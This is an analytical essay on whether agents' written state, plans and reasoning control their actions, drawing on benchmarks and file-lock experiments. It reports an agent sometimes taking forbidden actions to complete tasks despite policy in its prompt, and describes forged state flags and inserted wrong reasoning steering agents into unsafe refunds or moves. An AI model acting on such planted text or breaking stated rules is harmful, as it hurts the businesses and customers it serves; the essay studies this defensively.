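Suppose a tool result reads "identity check: passed", and the block directly below it copies this as `identity_verified = true`. The agent can look up the result about as easily as the flag, so it doesn't need the flag. We should therefore expect deleting the flag to change little while the tool result remains in the prompt, but to matter a great deal once a reset has removed the result. We can't predict from this argument which of the two the agent will follow if they conflict.

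A counter raised by one is almost as easy. If the prompt contains `refunds_issued = 1` and one more refund has just gone through, the agent shouldn't need to write "2" before it acts, because the new total takes a single addition. But it may well need the old value to avoid a recount. The hard part of a recount is finding every refund without counting any twice. The addition itself needs little circuit depth, since even 1,000 refunds can be added up in ten rounds. Most of Baherwani's models could count the variables in a short code snippet almost perfectly without reasoning, but Qwen3-235B could not. So the old count should matter more as the history gets longer, and less in stronger models. An agent that relies on the old count will also carry forward any error in it.

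Now suppose the shop gives each customer a trust level. Each purchase, return or dispute can change the level, and its effect depends on the current level. To work out the level after 60 events, the agent generally has to go through them in order. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly serial task into a few tokens, and that adding filler doesn't help. Some sequences have shortcuts (if an event resets the level, the earlier events no longer matter), but a model may not have learned them.

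A stored level removes most of this work. The agent computes each new level from only the previous level and the latest event, then writes it down for the next turn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that readable memory of this kind leaves opaque serial depth unchanged, while a memory made of raw activations could let that depth grow without limit. Of the three examples, editing the stored value should change the agent's actions most in this one, especially its direct actions. If the agent can reason first, it could recover the level without the block by writing out all 60 events, because its own text would then carry the computation.

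### Project Ariadne

Project Ariadne, Khanzadeh's test of a GPT-4o agent, found a similar split between recalling facts and calculating. After the agent wrote its reasoning and an answer, another model reversed the logic of the first step, and the agent continued from the altered step to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1, and Khanzadeh's measure of disagreement, φ, is 1 minus that rating. Khanzadeh counted a case as a violation of faithfulness if the answers stayed very similar despite a strong enough alteration.

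| Questions | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave essentially its original answer (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

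The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the agent often corrected the altered step in its later reasoning, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. Similarity is also an imprecise measure for comparing actions. "Refund the coat" and "do not refund the coat" are nearly identical as text, so the score depends on whether the judge gives enough weight to the word "not". *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter method, designing each alteration to imply a known new answer and checking whether the model switches to it.

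The sample size is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but reports an overall violation rate of 76.7% from 30 pieces of reasoning. The rates in the table can't all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 cases and one that rounds to 96% needs at least 23, for a total of 35. The experiments altered only the first reasoning step, tested only GPT-4o, and involved no tools. The gap between mathematics and recall is large and fits Lanham's results, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

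### From answering questions to acting repeatedly

An agent has to learn from its prompt whether a customer passed an identity check today, just as Mouseli and Moayedi's file-moving agent has to learn which files are locked. A flag stating such a fact therefore competes with the history more than with what the model learned in training, such as GPT-4o's knowledge of climate change. That should make agents easier to steer with text than Ariadne suggests. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested this with 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by inserting a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, and training the model to judge between actions reduced this to 28.25%.

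Other agents' actions are affected by their written reasoning but don't follow what it says. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), researchers edited the reasoning that DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, writes before it moves. They changed "is now holding" to "is now not holding", which amounts to flipping a flag, and "grasp" to "release". Neither edit detectably altered how close the gripper came to its target. Reversing the stated action changed the robot's movements less than replacing the reasoning with gibberish did.

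An agent can also have the right facts and still act badly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving around a simple grid. Editing the agents' reasoning strongly changed which actions they preferred, but changes in the correctness of their explicit beliefs accounted for only a small fraction of their action revisions. Most faithfulness tests can't separate beliefs from actions, because the whole task is to answer a question correctly.

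Small effects also accumulate when an agent acts over many turns. If a stale flag independently causes a wrong action in 2% of turns, a test with one answer per question could easily miss the effect, but the agent would take at least one wrong action in 64% of 50-turn runs. However, an agent sees the results of its actions. If the payment system rejects a refund because the customer is unverified, the agent can discover that the flag was wrong and stop relying on it.

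The results of an agent's actions can also make a false flag more convincing. If a forged `identity_verified = true` leads the agent to refund the coat and the payment goes through, the history now contains a large refund, which the shop's rules allow only after a passed identity check. When the same customer asks for a refund on another expensive item, the agent's earlier mistake serves as evidence for the flag, and the history no longer clearly contradicts it.

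## Do agents do better when they keep explicit state?

Agents often complete more tasks when they write their state down, although the gain varies widely between models and tasks. A higher success rate doesn't show that the recorded values govern the agent's actions. A status record usually also repeats the goal, adds tokens and changes how long the agent keeps working, and any of these could help an agent that ignores the recorded values. Researchers can sometimes separate these causes with an ablation, in which they remove one part of the design and run the agent again.

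### StateAct

StateAct, the design that Rozanov and Rei presented at a workshop in 2025, builds on an older one called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought and then an action. StateAct puts the goal and the current state in front of the thought. In the household simulation ALFWorld, a turn looks roughly like this:

```
Goal: put a clean mug on the shelf
Current location: sink 1
Current inventory: mug 2
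Locations visited: cabinet 1, table 1
Thought: I have the mug, so I should wash it.
Action: clean mug 2 with sink 1
```

The model picks up this format from worked examples in its prompt, without extra training. It writes the state lines itself, so they can be wrong. Rozanov and Rei found that 88% of gpt-3.5's lines matched the output of a simple rule-based tracker.

On ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, StateAct raised gpt-3.5's success rate from 64% to 77%, Mixtral-8x22B's from 73% to 84% and gpt-4o-mini's from 68% to 72%. Five smaller open models rose from 58% to 66% on average, but most of that gain came from Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 10% to 46%. The other four gained an average of 1.5 percentage points. (Rozanov and Rei give two figures for Gemma-2-27B with StateAct, 68% and 76%, and the higher one would raise that average to 3.5 points.) Qwen2.5-7B scored 31% when it wrote no thoughts, so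 part of its gain may reflect a baseline lowered by a ReAct format that suited it badly.

### Is it the state or the repeated goal?

Rozanov and Rei tested the same five open models on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online store) and TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft), using every combination of goal, state and thought. The table gives average success rates.

| Lines written before the action | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
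|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 19% | 27% |
| Thought (ReAct) | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| State | 51% | 31% | 22% |
| State and thought | 58% | 18% | 34% |
| Goal | 63% | 24% | 26% |
| Goal and thought | 65% | 18% | 30% |
| Goal and state | 56% | 29% | 21% |
| Goal, state and thought (StateAct) | 66% | 28% | 31% |

On ALFWorld, nearly all of the average gain over ReAct came from repeating the goal. Adding state lines to a bare action left success at 51%, and adding them to a thought left it at 58%. Adding the goal line raised these figures to 63% and 65%. Rozanov and Rei also conclude that the goal reminder matters most on this benchmark.

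But the averages hide large effects in opposite directions. With no thought or goal line, the state lines raised Qwen2.5-7B from 31% to 57% and cut Mistral-Small-24B from 29% to 9%, so they clearly changed what both models did.

The goal line can't explain the results on the other two benchmarks. On WebShop, state lines alone did better than the goal line alone (31% vs. 24% success), and on TextCraft the best combination was state and thought, without the goal line. But whether the state lines helped depended on what else the model wrote. On TextCraft they helped when the model also wrote a thought and hurt when it didn't. On WebShop they usually helped, but adding them to a thought with no goal line cut success from 26% to 18%. If the lines helped only by supplying a fact the model needed, we would expect them to help every time.

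*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) had the model relate its state to its goal before each action. A ReAct agent might write that it has found a spray bottle and should take it, while a ReflAct agent writes that it is at the cabinet, has found the bottle, and is therefore closer to putting it on the toilet. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of GPT-4o from 85.1% to 93.3% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 29.1% to 60.5%, but that of Llama-3.1-70B only from 81.3% to 83.6%.

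Kim and colleagues then took the ReflAct instruction apart, using Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld:

| What the model writes before acting | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| Its next step (ReAct) | 29.1% |
| Its state | 28.4% |
| The goal | 20.9% |
| State and goal | 29.9% |
| State, goal and next step | 39.6% |
| Its state in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5% |

For this model, repeating the goal was no better than writing nothing, which contradicts the StateAct result on the same benchmark. The two teams used different models and different worked examples, and either difference could explain the conflict. Stating both the goal and the current state did about as well as ReAct. Performance improved greatly only when the model worked out how the state related to the goal, so most of ReflAct's gain seems to come from better reasoning about the state, and little from writing the state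 down. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reflections in the worked examples, so Llama may also have benefited from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also stopped Llama-3.1-8B partway through a task, just after it had opened a microwave to heat an apple, and supplied different thoughts. A relevant thought concentrated the model's probability on suitable actions, while thoughts containing wrong or conflicting information shifted it toward unsuitable ones. The content of the thoughts therefore affected which actions the model favored, but the evidence comes from one moment in one task.

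In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced Llama's own thought with a description of the state from a separately trained model. Performance fell, which they attribute to incorrect guidance from that model. If they are right, Llama was acting on the supplied description, and errors in the description made its performance worse. The drop could also have come from Llama losing the chance to think before acting.

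### Does any extra text help?

None of these studies replaced the record with neutral filler of the same length, which would be the cleanest test of whether the added tokens alone help. But several results show that extra text alone isn't enough.

Rozanov and Rei rewrote StateAct's lines in JSON, a standard data format that wraps each name and value in quotation marks and braces. The fields stayed the same and the punctuation added tokens, yet gpt-3.5's success on ALFWorld fell from 77.0% to 58.5%, below ReAct's 63.7%. Putting ReAct into JSON lowered its success by less than one point. So for this model, the format of the record affected success more than having a record did. Builders who write their status blocks in JSON may not see the same penalty, because gpt-3.5 is an old model and had to generate the JSON itself, with its thought and action inside.

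*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools that let an agent record its thinking without giving it any new information. Scratchpad accepts free text and returns a confirmation. HypoTrack records a hypothesis about a software bug with a confidence level and a status, such as open or invalidated, and returns the list of hypotheses so far. Xu and colleagues compared these and three other designs with an agent that had only a command line. They ran Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of 65 bugs in each of the six setups, for a total of 11,700 runs.

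The share of bugs fixed was similar under every design. Xu and colleagues also measured how often five attempts at the same bug would all succeed:

| Model | Command line only | With Scratchpad | With HypoTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 4.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.0% | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6% | 27.9% | 31.5% |

With Scratchpad, all three models scored about two points lower, while HypoTrack made little difference. Judging from the logs, this is probably because of how the agents used the tools. What they wrote in the scratchpad was usually close to the reasoning that the same model wrote without it, so they were mostly restating thoughts they would have had anyway. Few agents used HypoTrack to compare explanations. In most runs, they either never called it or recorded a single hypothesis, often near the start, and updated its status near the end.

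These scratchpads seem to describe the agents' actions without governing them. The HypoTrack result is harder to interpret because its agents rarely record competing hypotheses, so there is little evidence about whether marking one "invalidated" would change what they do next.

### Is the agent just working for longer?

Fan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a written plan, using the harness that shows the model its `update_plan` list on every turn. Under the harness's instructions, the model must write a plan before doing anything else on a task of about three or more steps, keep exactly one item in progress, and mark each item completed as soon as it is done. For comparison, Fan and colleagues removed the tool, instructions, reminders and list, and kept everything else the same.

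The experiments tested three sizes of Nemotron-3, plus Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B, on 500 real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) and 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1). Each cell below gives the result without planning, then with it.

| Model | SWE-bench success | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
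| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's success on SWE-bench, and this was the only statistically significant change in success. The two strongest models did about as well with planning as without it, but their costs on SWE-bench fell by about 30%.

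To find out why, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label what the agent was doing on each turn, such as locating the bug, fixing it or verifying the fix. Its labels agreed with human ones about 94% of the time. Without planning, half of the 30B model's SWE-bench runs ended within 5 turns, and 68.6% of runs ended before the agent edited any source code. With planning, the median run lasted 40 turns and 27.8% ended without an edit.

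Planning raised the success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%, and the whole gain came from more runs reaching an edit. Without planning, about 31% of runs reached an edit, and roughly 43% of those fixed the bug. With planning, 72% reached an edit, and about 35% of those fixed the bug. The additional runs may have involved harder bugs, so the lower rate doesn't show that planning made the edits worse.

This could happen without the model following its plan. Requiring an agent to call a planning tool on its first turn prevents it from stopping on that turn, and a list with unfinished items may encourage it to continue, whatever the items are. Fan and colleagues switched the instructions, the reminders and the list on and off together, so their results can't show which of these kept the agent working, or whether it carried out the steps it had planned. Showing the agent a plan from a different task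 would help separate the effect of the list's content from the effect of having a list.

The 30B result is also compatible with Xu's finding that recording tools made little difference to a model of similar size. Qwen3Coder-30B averaged more than 60 steps per run with only a command line, so it had no similar tendency to quit early that a record could correct. Xu's tools were also optional, whereas the planning harness showed the model the list on every turn.

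Planning shortened the stronger models' runs. The median on SWE-bench fell from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Most of the eliminated turns were checks the agent made after the fix. Perhaps ticking off the last item led the agent to stop, which would be a content effect. The shorter runs aren't obviously better, since some of those checks might have caught a mistake, but the drops in success (2.0 points and 0.4 points) are small enough to be chance.

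The 120B model's results are hard to explain by simply dividing models into weak and strong. With planning on, 24.4% of its SWE-bench runs ended without an edit, up from 15.6%. Its costs on the benchmark also rose, and its success rate was slightly lower.

The runs with StateAct were shorter, so longer runs can't explain gpt-3.5's gain. Rozanov and Rei report an average of 31.5 steps on ALFWorld with ReAct and 19.1 with StateAct. StateAct averaged 22.5 steps without the state lines and 20.1 without the goal line. Part of the difference between ReAct and StateAct probably reflects StateAct's higher success rate, since a failing agent can keep going until the 50-step limit.

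### Is the record replacing lost information?

A record can help agents that can't see their whole history by giving them facts they would otherwise have lost. Chen, Li and Qin (2026), in *From Interaction to Capability*, built such a record for agents that operate phone apps. It lists what the task requires, which requirements the agent has met, and the values the agent has found so far. An item counts as done only when the screen confirms it, so typing text into a form (a draft) or clicking "Save" (an attempt) is not enough.

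This record raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate from 12.0% to 28.2% on MobileWorld, a set of long phone tasks that often span several apps. The agent sees only limited recent history, so a meeting time it read in an email may no longer be visible when it opens the calendar. Keeping such details available could account for much of the gain. The harness also does some of the agent's planning by working out which requirements are ready to tackle next.

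Explicit state may do more than replace information the agent can no longer see. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) comes close to testing this on 93 desktop tasks that involve several applications. The full agent, which kept three screenshots, scored 89.5%. With the harness's state signals turned off, the score was 82.9% when the agent could see only the latest screenshot and 84.0% when it could see all of them. This suggests that the signals help even when every screenshot is visible, although the comparison also changed how much history the agent could see. The test turned off five features at once, including the remaining step budget, a reminder to save, and a mechanism that refuses actions that keep failing. Each setting ran only once, and the drops from the full agent's score amount to about five or six tasks.

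Agents seem to lose little when old information is removed if they can get it back by other means. Fan's harness replaces bulky old tool results in the history with short stubs, and in some settings the model could retrieve the originals with a tool called `recall_event`. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered this tool, no model ever called it. Average use was 0.54 calls per task with the smallest context window (32,000 tokens) and 0.007 with the largest (128,000). Across 32 matched comparisons, adding the tool raised success in 15, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in 3. According to the tool's description, the agent can often reread the file or rerun the command instead. A coding agent usually can, but a phone agent that has left an email would have to navigate back to it.

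Explicit state may help an agent finish its task without keeping the agent within the rules. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) reports ablations of the E-Ledger harness using GLM-5.3-Flash. Removing state tracking hurt performance because, on long workflows, the agent could lose track of the current state of the records it was editing and then take wrong actions. Removing the code layer that approves each action did not change how many tasks the agent completed, but the agent broke policy more often. It sometimes took a forbidden action to finish a task even though the policy was in its prompt.

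## Does the action follow the reasoning written just before it?

An agent can break a rule even when the rule and the relevant facts are in its prompt, as the E-Ledger agent sometimes did. Many agents write reasoning before acting, and a fact in the prompt may have little effect on the action until the model uses it in that reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this in October 2026 with their file-moving agent, which has to obey a rule about locked files while the locks keep changing.

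### The file-lock task

The agent works in a small file system with three log files (`alpha.log`, `beta.log` and `gamma.log`) and `report.txt`. Each file is locked or unlocked and sits in either the `/logs` or `/archive` folder. The agent has up to eight turns and issues one command in each, such as `stat` to check a file's lock or `mv` to archive a file. Its instructions are to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave `report.txt` locked at the end.

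The opening message lists every file's lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file, which locks an unlocked file or unlocks a locked one. The agent sees which file the job toggled but not the new value. In one episode, this is what happened to `beta.log`:

| Point in the episode | What the agent sees | Actual lock afterwards |
|---|---|---|
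| Start | `beta.log: locked` | Locked |
| After command 4 | The job toggled the lock on `beta.log` | Unlocked |
| Command 5, `stat beta.log` | `beta.log: unlocked` | Unlocked |
| Command 6, `mv beta.log` | The file moved, then the job toggled its lock again | Locked |

After command 4, the opening line is out of date. The agent can still work out the lock's state from the history, because an odd number of toggles reverses the last known value and an even number restores it. Here, one toggle changes the state from locked to unlocked, so the file is safe to move. In this episode, Qwen3-8B, acting without reasoning, used a turn to check the lock before it moved the file.

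Every observation and command stays in the prompt in all versions of the experiment, so the agent always has the evidence it needs. Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often it broke the rule:

```
violation rate = attempts on locked files / all attempts
```

An attempt is a command to move or delete a file that is still in `/logs`. The file system refuses the command if the file is locked, so the violation rate measures what the agent tries to do.

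The main experiments used two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each can either write reasoning before a command or issue the command directly, with no change to its weights.

### Writing reasoning and keeping it

Reasoning could help this agent by giving the model extra computation just before the action and, if it stays in the prompt, by giving the model something to consult on later turns. By default, the Qwen chat format deletes the reasoning after each turn and keeps only the short reply that followed it. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran versions that kept everything and versions that deleted the reply too, leaving only the command.

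| Violation rate | No reasoning | Reasoning, only commands kept | Reasoning, replies kept | Reasoning, everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from writing reasoning at the current step, and it remained when the harness deleted all earlier reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B archived about 1.4 files per episode instead of 0.8, and completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes instead of 44%. It also checked locks about half as often, so the agents weren't just being more cautious.

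Keeping the reasoning helped more in the longer episodes, which had sixteen turns and seven toggles, where it reduced the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It would probably have helped even more if the harness had removed or summarized the old observations, as many harnesses do on long tasks.

Keeping an agent's earlier replies also reduced violations when it wrote no new reasoning. Across 400 saved decisions per model, violations fell from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-8B also made more permitted log-file moves (41, up from 30), but Qwen3.5-9B made fewer (27, down from 40), so part of its drop in violations came from acting less often.

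### When a kept note goes stale

A kept reply works like a status record the agent wrote for itself, and it can likewise go out of date. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi found points where the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked. They compared its next command with and without a new announcement that the job had toggled that file. The toggle locks the file, so the agent should stop moving it.

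The table shows in how many of 75 cases the agent moved the file. The number before each arrow is the count without a toggle, and the number after it is the count with a toggle that made the move unsafe.

| Model | No reasoning, no note | No reasoning, note kept | Reasoning, no note | Reasoning, note kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10 → 10 | 36 → 31 | 36 → 19 | 52 → 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 → 20 | 33 → 17 | 46 → 13 | 40 → 1 |

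With a note but no reasoning, Qwen3-8B barely responded to the toggle. Keeping the note, which was now wrong, raised its unsafe moves from 10 to 31. This seems to be partly because the note discouraged checking. After the toggle, the agent checked the file in 32 cases without the note and 21 with it. The stale note did not have this effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which made 20 unsafe moves without it and 17 with it.

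When the models reasoned before acting, their moves followed the toggle much more closely. Qwen3.5-9B went from 40 moves to 1, often checking the file instead. Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves, each time with a file that the job had also toggled earlier in the episode. In its reasoning, the model had wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked, in eleven cases even after noting that the job had toggled it "again".

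Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was confusing the two announcements, so they labeled each one with its position, as in "Event after command 4". In a fresh run, the labels cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 when it reasoned before acting. The labels had no clear effect when it acted without reasoning.

For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a session that expires after the agent notes that the customer is verified. An agent that acts directly might follow the note and send the money, even though the expiry message is in its prompt.

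### Would an accurate table do instead?

If reasoning helps only by working out the current locks, giving the agent the correct locks should work just as well. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts for each model and inserted different text just before the command. The table gives violations out of attempts.

| Inserted text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
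| Dots, to the length of the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

(The rates without reasoning are higher than in the full episodes. These prompts come from later turns of episodes in which the agent had been reasoning, and the model always chose its most probable command.)

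The dots had no clear effect, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. Fluent reasoning about the same task but from a different episode did not lower the rate either, so the content has to fit the agent's actual situation.

The accurate table helped, but much less than the model's own reasoning. Qwen3-8B still tried to move files that the table listed as locked. Its violation rate per attempt fell from 49% to 32%, but its violations over the 400 prompts rose from 21 to 32 because the table made it act more often, more than doubling its attempts. Without the table, its next command was a lock check in 155 cases and a move in 79. With the table, it was a lock check in 18 cases and a move in 148. Qwen3.5-9B also made over twice as many attempts, and its violations stayed almost level (21 without the table and 20 with it).

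The table usefully raised permitted attempts from 22 to 69 for Qwen3-8B and from 31 to 108 for Qwen3.5-9B, both higher than with the model's own reasoning. But it didn't constrain the agent. A builder who adds a status block to stop forbidden actions could see forbidden attempts fall as a share of all attempts but rise in total.

The ordinary episodes show the same weakness. Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files when it acted without reasoning. In 106 of them, the last written value for the file was "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the prompt already contained the correct value. Reasoning almost eliminated violations on files whose locks had never changed. So besides helping the model track changes, reasoning seems to help it connect a fact it already has with the commands the rule allows.

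### Swapping the reasoning

The action might still depend directly on the history and merely agree with the reasoning. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of prompts that differed in one word, the initial lock value of a log file that the history never mentioned again. After the model wrote reasoning for each prompt, they swapped the reasoning within each pair.

This is how often the model moved the file:

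| History | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| Unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
| Locked | Written for locked | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocked | Written for unlocked | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | Written for unlocked | 43 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, both models moved a locked file about as often as they would an unlocked one. When the history changed but the reasoning stayed the same, at most two pairs differed in whether the model moved the file. By the definition used earlier, the reasoning governed this action. The history still shifted the probability of the move somewhat, but rarely by enough to change the command.

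This test is more convincing than most tests that edit a model's reasoning, because the model itself had written the inserted text for a nearly identical prompt and so was less likely to process it as foreign.

The same table also reports a test of a bare state value. Changing one word in the opening message from "locked" to "unlocked" led Qwen3-8B to move the file in 14 more pairs when it acted directly and in 45 more when it reasoned first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the increases were 22 and 41. A written value can therefore have a large effect on the action, but the effect was larger when the model reasoned first.

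### A fact and a conclusion about what to do

Swapping replaces everything in the reasoning, including the facts, the plan and the choice of command. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore tried a smaller edit. In the model's finished reasoning, they reversed only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked and left the conclusions unchanged. Only one pair showed a change in whether the model moved the file.

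One of the edited examples suggests why. Qwen3.5-9B's altered reasoning contained the line "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", but the model still left `alpha.log` where it was and locked `report.txt`, as it had planned. The edit did make Qwen3-8B much less confident that the file was locked when asked directly. The move's log-probability rose about 28% as much as in a full swap, but the move typically remained very unlikely because it had started out so improbable. The edit also missed some statements, such as those that used a pronoun or listed several files together. Even so, the model appears to have followed its conclusion about what to do rather than a stated fact that contradicted it.

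In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite edit at the carmaker Li Auto. Their model takes a camera image from a car in an underground car park, writes its reasoning, and gives a command such as "turn right". After the model wrote its reasoning, they reversed the direction in its conclusion but left its description of the scene intact. In one example, the edited text cited a left-turn sign for the elevator and then concluded that the car should turn right. The model's F1 score for choosing the correct command fell from 72.1 to 16.8 out of 100. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed passage that always recommended a right turn lowered the score to 11.8.

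The reversed directions don't rule out simple word copying, although Lin and colleagues argue that they do. A model that copied the last direction it read would fail in the same way. Under either explanation, the stated action overrode correct facts in the same passage and in the image.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to give a path as coordinates. Reversing the directions raised the average error only from 1.83 to 1.88 meters, although some of the reasoning for this task contained few direction words to reverse. This fits the earlier finding that editing a robot arm's reasoning barely affected where its gripper went. Written conclusions may have more effect on actions that the model also writes in words, such as `mv beta.log` or a call to a refund tool.

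Mouseli and Moayedi provide some further evidence from kept notes. They sorted the sentences in earlier replies by whether they named a file's lock, contained an action word such as "move" or "check", or did both. Each model then made 400 decisions without new reasoning.

| Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B violations | Qwen3.5-9B violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 39 |
| "Noted." repeated | 21 | 26 |
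| Sentences with only a lock value | 14 | 24 |
| Sentences with only an action word | 12 | 13 |
| Sentences with both | 9 | 8 |
| Everything | 6 | 4 |

For Qwen3.5-9B, bare lock values did little better than a meaningless repeated word, while sentences that combined a value with an action word did much better. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, but the gap between bare values and the combined sentences could be due to chance.

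In the refund agent's block, `identity_verified = false` only records a fact, while `coat: do not refund until the customer passes an identity check` gives the action to take. These results suggest that the second wording should have more control over direct actions, because the model doesn't have to work out what the fact implies. A wrong conclusion stated this way is also more dangerous than a wrong fact. Zhang and colleagues compared similar wordings in their checklist experiment.

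The timing of a correction should matter too. If an employee resets the flag before the agent reasons, the agent can use the new value. But if the agent has already written "identity confirmed, so refund the coat", changing the flag alone may not stop the refund. The employee would need to remove that conclusion or make the agent reason again.

### Cases where the lock has changed

In the swap experiment above, the file's lock never changed. Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the experiment with files whose lock the job had toggled once, so the correct lock state was the opposite of the written value. Each cell shows moves of a file now locked, then moves of a file now unlocked.

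| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B (122 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (303 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 / 4 | 98 / 13 |
| The model's own | 4 / 37 | 7 / 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 / 4 | 12 / 7 |

Without reasoning, both models tended to follow the outdated value. Reasoning corrected this for Qwen3-8B, and swapping the reasoning reversed its behavior, as it had with unchanged locks.

Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning, by contrast, prevented most unsafe moves but did not lead it to move the files that had become available, and swapping the reasoning made little difference. A swap can redirect the model only if the two pieces of reasoning lead to different actions, and here they mostly led to the same one, so this result doesn't show that the model's actions were independent of its reasoning. When the locks were unchanged, Qwen3.5-9B did follow swapped reasoning, including in a second set of 303 pairs,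 where it moved the locked file 155 times.

### Can the agent's own answer reveal what it will do?

If an agent acts without writing reasoning, a builder could ask it about the state instead. Mouseli and Moayedi added the question "Is f currently locked?" to the prompts, where f is a file name, and scored the answers. A score of 1 means the model always rated locked files as more likely to be locked than unlocked ones, and 0.5 is chance.

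| Last written value | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, own reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still correct | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Outdated | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-8B's direct answers about outdated values were worse than chance because it tended to repeat the old value. Its answers about current values were almost perfect, yet most of its violations in direct episodes involved files whose written value was current. So the agent can probably answer correctly about a lock and then try to move the file anyway.

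Probes, simple classifiers trained to predict which files are locked from the model's internal activations, did no better. For Qwen3-8B, they were about as accurate as a classifier that used only the words in the visible prompt (79% and 77%, after adjusting for unequal numbers of locked and unlocked files). The probes became much less reliable when the written value was outdated.

The answer and the action seem to draw on different parts of the prompt, so a correct answer is weak evidence about what the agent will do next. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in one lock value, copied the activations at chosen tokens from one run into the other, and measured how much of the difference in output this reproduced. Copying from the history after the lock statement reproduced up to 57% of the difference in the action in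 Qwen3-8B and 39% in Qwen3.5-9B, but at most 19% and 6% of the difference in the answer to the question. Copying from the question itself reproduced up to 72% and 75% of the difference in the answer.

### Do other models follow inserted reasoning?

The two main models in the file-lock tests are small and come from one developer. Mouseli and Moayedi also tested other Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Writing out reasoning reduced violations at every size, but they ran the swaps only on the two main models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a similar result for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose actions in a grid world followed reasoning copied from other decisions.

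Larger models aren't necessarily harder to mislead. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted unhelpful text into models' reasoning and found that they recovered poorly. The large models identified such text almost perfectly when asked to, but this did not help them recover. When the inserted text was short and irrelevant, the smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest.

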